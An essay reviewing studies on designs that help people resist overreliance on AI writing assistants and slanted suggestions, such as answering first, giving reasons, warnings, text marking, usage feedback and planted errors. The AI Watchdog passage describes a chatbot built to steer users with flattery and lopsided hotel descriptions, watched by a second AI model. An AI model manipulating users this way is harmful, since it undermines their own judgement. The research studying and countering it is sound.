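A checklist or a compulsory pause can make a doctor reconsider a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these devices, known as cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong a quarter of the time.

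One forcing design made people choose before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
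|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67 per cent correct, compared with 72), but the difference is so small that it could be chance. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

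Unlike waiting, answering first leaves a record, which is partly why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. Someone who waits 30 seconds may form her own view or look at her phone, and nobody can tell afterwards which she did. If the analyst had written "it depends on how the cleaners would get home" before any grey text appeared, she could have gone back two weeks later and compared that sentence with her memo.

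She would still have had to make the comparison. Writing down their own view first didn't fully protect the physicians who used CORA or the writers whom Röttger and colleagues studied.

Adding more obstacles after the first answer seems to help little. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

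These additions made people follow bad advice less often, but mostly because they followed all advice less often. Only the reminder improved people's judgement of when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. When the answer was left out, people relied on themselves more appropriately but took significantly longer. Because everyone answered first, we can't tell from this experiment how much answering first had already helped.

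All these experiments measured accuracy on questions with right answers. The case for answering first to guard against slanted suggestions rests on the finding by Bhat and colleagues that inline suggestions draw writers into judging ready-made sentences instead of forming their own ideas. A writer who forms her view before the suggestions start has something to judge them against. This is a good argument, but testing it would require giving people the same slanted assistant before and after they had written down their view.

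### Making people give their reasons

The experiment closest to the analyst's situation took place in a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed revision added a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references, one misinterpreted a possible result, one added an irrelevant data source, and one restructured the proposal so that the hypothesis was buried under background information.

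In a comparison of 129 students, some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. The students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent for the others, which is about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions for a typical student. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86 per cent compared with 81 per cent.

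This is the clearest case of a design that makes people more discerning rather than just more cautious. It is less clear why it worked, because many of the written reasons were superficial and the students may not have thought deeply about each suggestion. Perhaps having to write anything at all slowed them down, or they didn't want to put their names to a silly reason. They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, sometimes because they didn't know enough about the subject to see the problem.

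The irrelevant data and the buried hypothesis resemble the cost comparison in the night bus memo, because a suggestion with either flaw can contain nothing false and still serve the writer badly. But the fall from 65 to 41 per cent covers all four kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show how well students resisted these two. The students had also finished a draft before they saw any suggestions, whereas the analyst had written only half a sentence.

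Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask students to justify each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. This wouldn't work for inline completions, because a writer who had to write 50 words to accept a nine-word suggestion would switch the software off. Giving reasons makes more sense for a few large decisions, such as choosing a memo's main question.

### Assistants that question, warn or disagree

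An AI system can also ask its user questions. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged the logic of statements better when the AI phrased its feedback as a question than when it explained the problem or gave no feedback. A question leaves the reasoning to the person, though someone has to choose the right question.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that is. The researchers gave 214 people five work tasks, such as making sense of a set of product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI system's plan and draft, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the five. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some answered no questions.

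People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered questions about changed steps, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgements than no questions. The paper recommends assumption questions, but its results support only the weaker claim that they work better than questions about changed steps, and the adjusted analysis casts doubt on that claim too.

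*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether people resist steering, which is a different outcome from whether they spot errors. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. It might describe one hotel warmly over several sentences and another in one plain sentence, or flatter the user before making a recommendation. A second AI model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider.

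People chose the option the chatbot favoured 71.7 per cent of the time without any help, 53.7 per cent with warnings they could dismiss, and 63 per cent when they had to type a reply to each warning before continuing. The last figure wasn't reliably different from either of the others. Telling people about the tactics beforehand made no significant difference, with or without an exercise.

The barking dog experiment is some evidence for Williams-Ceci's idea that warnings, which failed in her team's experiment, might work if they appeared alongside the biased suggestion. But the barking dog experiment had only 30 people per group, and it measured what they chose, not what they came to believe.

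The experiment also can't show whether people became more discerning, because the favoured option wasn't necessarily the worse one and the researchers didn't measure whether people also rejected sound advice. About a third of the warnings appeared where the researchers had planned no manipulation, so general wariness could explain the result. 80 per cent of participants never clicked the flag that marked a message as manipulative, and people with warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. They seem to have resisted steering that they either couldn't point out or didn't bother to.

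A monitor like this would find less evidence of bias in the analyst's memo, where the nine words about cost are sensible, than in two visibly unequal descriptions of hotels.

An assistant could instead argue the other side, and Bo and colleagues mention experiments with models that give contrary advice to make users consider alternatives. This should help if a slanted assistant influences users mainly by bringing some considerations to mind and leaving out others. But the other side of an argument often shares its framing. A chatbot asked to disagree with the analyst might reply that the cost per passenger is lower than it looks once fixed costs are spread across the network. She would then still be debating cost, without considering the cleaners. Asking her "Who uses this bus, and what would they do without it?" would help more, although the results with assumption questions are a reason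 not to trust a question just because it sounds right.

### Marking and logging what came from the AI

If people forget which words an AI supplied, software could keep a record. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a writing tool that highlights AI-written text in orange and lets writers mark in green the passages that the AI influenced. It also shows a timeline of their requests to the AI and the percentage of the text that is theirs.

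Thirteen creative writers each wrote one story with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chatbot beside a text editor, spending 20 minutes on each. AI-written text made up 3.5 per cent of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7 per cent of the others. The writers also said they would be more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark stories under their own names, rating their comfort at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the others.

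This shows that marking can change behaviour, but perhaps not in a way that reduces absorption. The writers asked the AI for new material about as often with HaLLMark as without it. The count of AI-written text left out anything a writer had since reworded, and one writer said the highlighting encouraged them "to modify text generated by the machine". The AI's idea can remain after rewording has removed the orange highlighting. Since people tend to treat ideas they have worked to improve as their own, a tool that encourages rewording might make absorption more likely. Hoque and colleagues didn't test whether writers caught more errors or noticed a slant.

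Percentages would also have reassured the analyst. Only nine of the memo's 1,200 words came from the accepted phrase, so she would have seen a figure of over 99 per cent for her own writing. One of the HaLLMark writers was pleased to see a figure of "90 or 95%". A better tool would mark the later text that an accepted phrase influenced, but software can't easily identify which paragraphs exist because of an earlier one.

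In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried to measure influence beyond copying. In their main study, 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry, and those who had seen a full AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The researchers then built an editor that shows writers, as they work, how much their text resembles the AI's. It made people more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tried it.

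Most tools mark a suggestion only until the writer accepts it. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends making acceptance a deliberate step and keeping AI text visibly different until then, and notes that in its own system the difference disappears after acceptance. A log can preserve a record of which text came from AI. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, describes Reactant, a system in which a writer types a request such as "shorten" next to a passage and an AI agent carries it out. Reactant stores the request with the text before and after the change, so a co-author who finds an unfamiliar sentence can trace it. Three colleagues used it for four months, which shows that people can work this way but not that they check more carefully. With inline completion, the writer makes no request, so there is none to store.

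Even a complete record may not change a person's mind about whose idea something was. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI image editing, found that looking through the history sometimes reminded people of choices they had forgotten, but didn't always change how they divided the credit. The analyst might see from a log that the software suggested the cost comparison and sincerely reply that she would have thought of it anyway.

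A log may be most useful to someone other than the writer. If the department learned that its software had favoured budget language in March, it could use the log to find the memos that contained accepted phrases about cost and reopen them. The analyst wouldn't need to remember which phrases she had accepted or notice the slant herself.

### Feedback on how people use AI

Software can also tell people about their own habits instead of marking the text. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in Britain who practised arithmetic with fractions. Each person did ten practice problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, and the other four groups had an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request.

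After every problem, people in two of those groups received feedback on how they had just used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to pay attention to next. For example, someone who had asked for a full solution might be told that the assistant had done the step they needed to practise. The feedback didn't include an instruction to ask for less help.

Two groups could earn points, which had no cash value, for doing more of the work themselves. One of these groups also received the feedback. A correct answer was worth 10 points if participants had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

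| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). These ratios describe the change for a given person, and the group averages changed less. With the groups combined, people with feedback asked for the answer to about one problem in nine and scored about 66 per cent on the test, on average. People without feedback asked for the answer to about one problem in six and scored about 60 per cent.

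The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for complete answers repeatedly. With or without feedback, just under 40 per cent of people asked the assistant for at least one complete answer. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without it.

The points had no reliable effect on either outcome. They did make people use the assistant less, so people may have avoided help in general, including guidance that had no downside. People given points also reported more effort than people given feedback. Rewarding people for using less AI apparently works less well than helping them see which kind of use has a downside.

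The odds ratios make the benefit of feedback look more certain than it is. The plausible range is 0.22 to 1.00 for the first ratio and 0.98 to 2.33 for the second, where 1 means no effect. Both results were significant only because Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test for an effect in one direction. That is legitimate, but both would have narrowly missed significance on the more common two-sided test.

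It is also unclear how much harm the assistant did without feedback. People who used it that way didn't do reliably worse on the test than people who had practised alone, and people who got feedback did about as well as those who had practised alone. The test came straight after ten short problems, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of feedback would have lasted a week.

The researchers measured learning and had set up the assistant to get the arithmetic right, so the experiment shows how people might keep the skill they need for checking, but not whether they would use it. Similar feedback for the analyst might read, "In your last ten memos, the software suggested the main question seven times." This seems worth trying, and the software would have the data, but identifying a memo's main question is much harder than identifying a request for the answer to a sum.

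### Letting people see the system fail

People who have only seen a system succeed have little reason to check it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice than the others did, though still not all of it. The study was small, and looking up information is not the same as catching errors, but the result makes sense because people who have seen a machine fail know what to look for.

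People usually see a new product work well before they see it fail, and they come to trust a good writing assistant after a long run of sound suggestions. A department could instead use the first hour with new software to show staff some of its worst output.

Training people to notice slant would need a different kind of example. Seeing the software invent a passenger figure would teach the analyst to check figures. To learn to notice slant, she might read 30 completions of half-sentences like hers, each reasonable by itself, and count how many mention money.

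Telling people about failures appears to help less than letting them experience failures. The advance briefing in *AI Watchdog* didn't significantly reduce steering. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies with 7,286 people. Training against emotional manipulation helped participants recognize it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

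AI literacy courses face the same problem. The course that the physicians in Pakistan took didn't fully protect them from planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. Tao and colleagues describe a writing course in which students learned a method for working with AI and kept a log of their decisions. Their writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking more highly, but the study didn't look at which suggestions they accepted. Buçinca and colleagues note that in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than courses about bias have. Courses can still fill gaps in knowledge, which caused some of Tao's students to miss flaws, but they are less likely to make people use what they know during routine work.

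Organizations can also train people during ordinary work by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that when staff miss them, the organization should give them a break, a different task or more training. If the software reveals each planted error as soon as someone accepts it, people also get feedback that they normally don't get on slanted suggestions. Such feedback helped people in experiments by Jones and colleagues, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments when it was combined with payment.

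But planted errors are a poor test of one person and work much better for checking on a whole department. Suppose the department plants ten a month in each person's suggestions and the analyst normally catches 60 per cent. Even if her vigilance never changes, she will catch four or fewer about one month in six by luck. A manager who sent her for retraining after each such month would be punishing her for bad luck. Across 20 people and 200 planted errors, a fall from 60 to 40 per cent would be too large to put down to luck.

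The planted errors also need to be as subtle as the software's real ones, or staff will learn to catch only crude errors. The software must remove any planted error that people accept, so that a council doesn't cut a bus route because of a training exercise.

### Practice, breaks and who does the checking

Some remedies change people's work routines rather than the software. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the tasks they usually give to AI themselves, so that they keep the expertise to judge its work. If the analyst is like the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested, her thinking skills will fade before her routine ones, so she should practise deciding what a memo is about rather than composing sentences. Practice alone won't be enough, since doing the task without AI first didn't protect Vicente and Matute's volunteers from the AI's errors.

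To deal with fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task, and shifts that divide long periods of oversight among several people. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an output's approval from approving it, and drop targets that reward volume alone. The proposals draw on research into other kinds of work, and the paper doesn't test them on users of AI agents.

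Most of them do have the practical advantage of not depending on the user's judgement when it is failing. A reviewer may not realize she is tired, but her shift still ends at a set time. Rest would help the analyst less, because she wasn't tired when she pressed Tab.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organizations also watch for signs that checking has lapsed, such as reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complicated. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people adapt to whatever managers measure. If a department rewards long reviews, for example, staff will leave the document open while they do something else.

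### Why people dislike what helps them

Designers have a commercial reason to avoid many of these remedies. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that people rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, although those who answered them accepted the most flawed work. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar result in education, where students learned more from demanding, active teaching than from easy, passive teaching but thought the opposite.

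People seem to judge a tool partly by how smoothly their work goes, and checking interrupts the work. They also can't see the benefit of checking, because an analyst who avoids writing a slanted memo never sees the slanted version. A company that keeps whichever version of its software gets better ratings or has more of its suggestions accepted would therefore tend to remove designs that make people check, even if nobody there wanted users to be careless.

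Some remedies do annoy people, but annoyance isn't a sign that a remedy is working, and the link between the two is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex than the AI with explanations, but they weren't reliably less willing to use them. The writers preferred HaLLMark to the plain chatbot for tracking their use of AI. In *AI Watchdog*, only the warnings that people could dismiss had a clear effect, and forcing people to type a reply added no detectable benefit.

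Another concern was that these designs would mostly help people who already enjoy hard thinking. In the meal experiment, only those people made significantly more fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, people who enjoyed hard thinking less improved almost as much, from 9 to 26 per cent, compared with 8 to 29 per cent for those who enjoyed it more.

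Someone other than the user may have to choose these designs, as employers choose safety equipment. An employer sees the results of many memos, so it can learn things that one user can't. It will have to pick designs that staff won't work around, since anyone who finds the approved assistant tiresome can paste a draft into another one.

### A routine for the night bus memo

For the analyst, applying the best-supported measures would mean changing when the software is on. It would make no suggestions until she had written two sentences by herself, one on what the decision depends on and one on who would be affected. She would then be answering first on the one choice that shaped the whole memo. This might take her three minutes, and afterwards she could use inline completion freely for the other pages.

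Before sending the memo, she would compare those two sentences with its recommendation. If the memo's focus had moved from the cleaners to the cost per passenger, she would explain why in a line or two. This borrows from the experiment with Tao's students, but she would give reasons only once instead of at every suggestion. She might have a good explanation, since people often change their minds for the better while they write. If she couldn't think of one, she would have found the problem before the councillor did.

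The department could also log accepted suggestions, plant a few each month and count the results for the whole office, and have staff occasionally write a memo without AI. These measures have less evidence behind them, but they cost little. To test the full routine, the department could give all staff a completion tool with a known slant, have only half of them follow the routine, and compare the two groups' memos and opinions. Nearly all the experiments on these designs have measured learning or factual accuracy. *AI Watchdog* did measure steering, but it tested choices made in a chat.

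Such a test might miss a weakness in the routine if it lasted only a day. The routine relies on the analyst's first two sentences not coming from the software. After a year of completions about value for money, she may turn the software off, think carefully for three minutes, and still write that the decision depends on the cost per passenger. Her finished memo would match those sentences perfectly, and probably only a colleague who had approached the question differently would ask about the cleaners.
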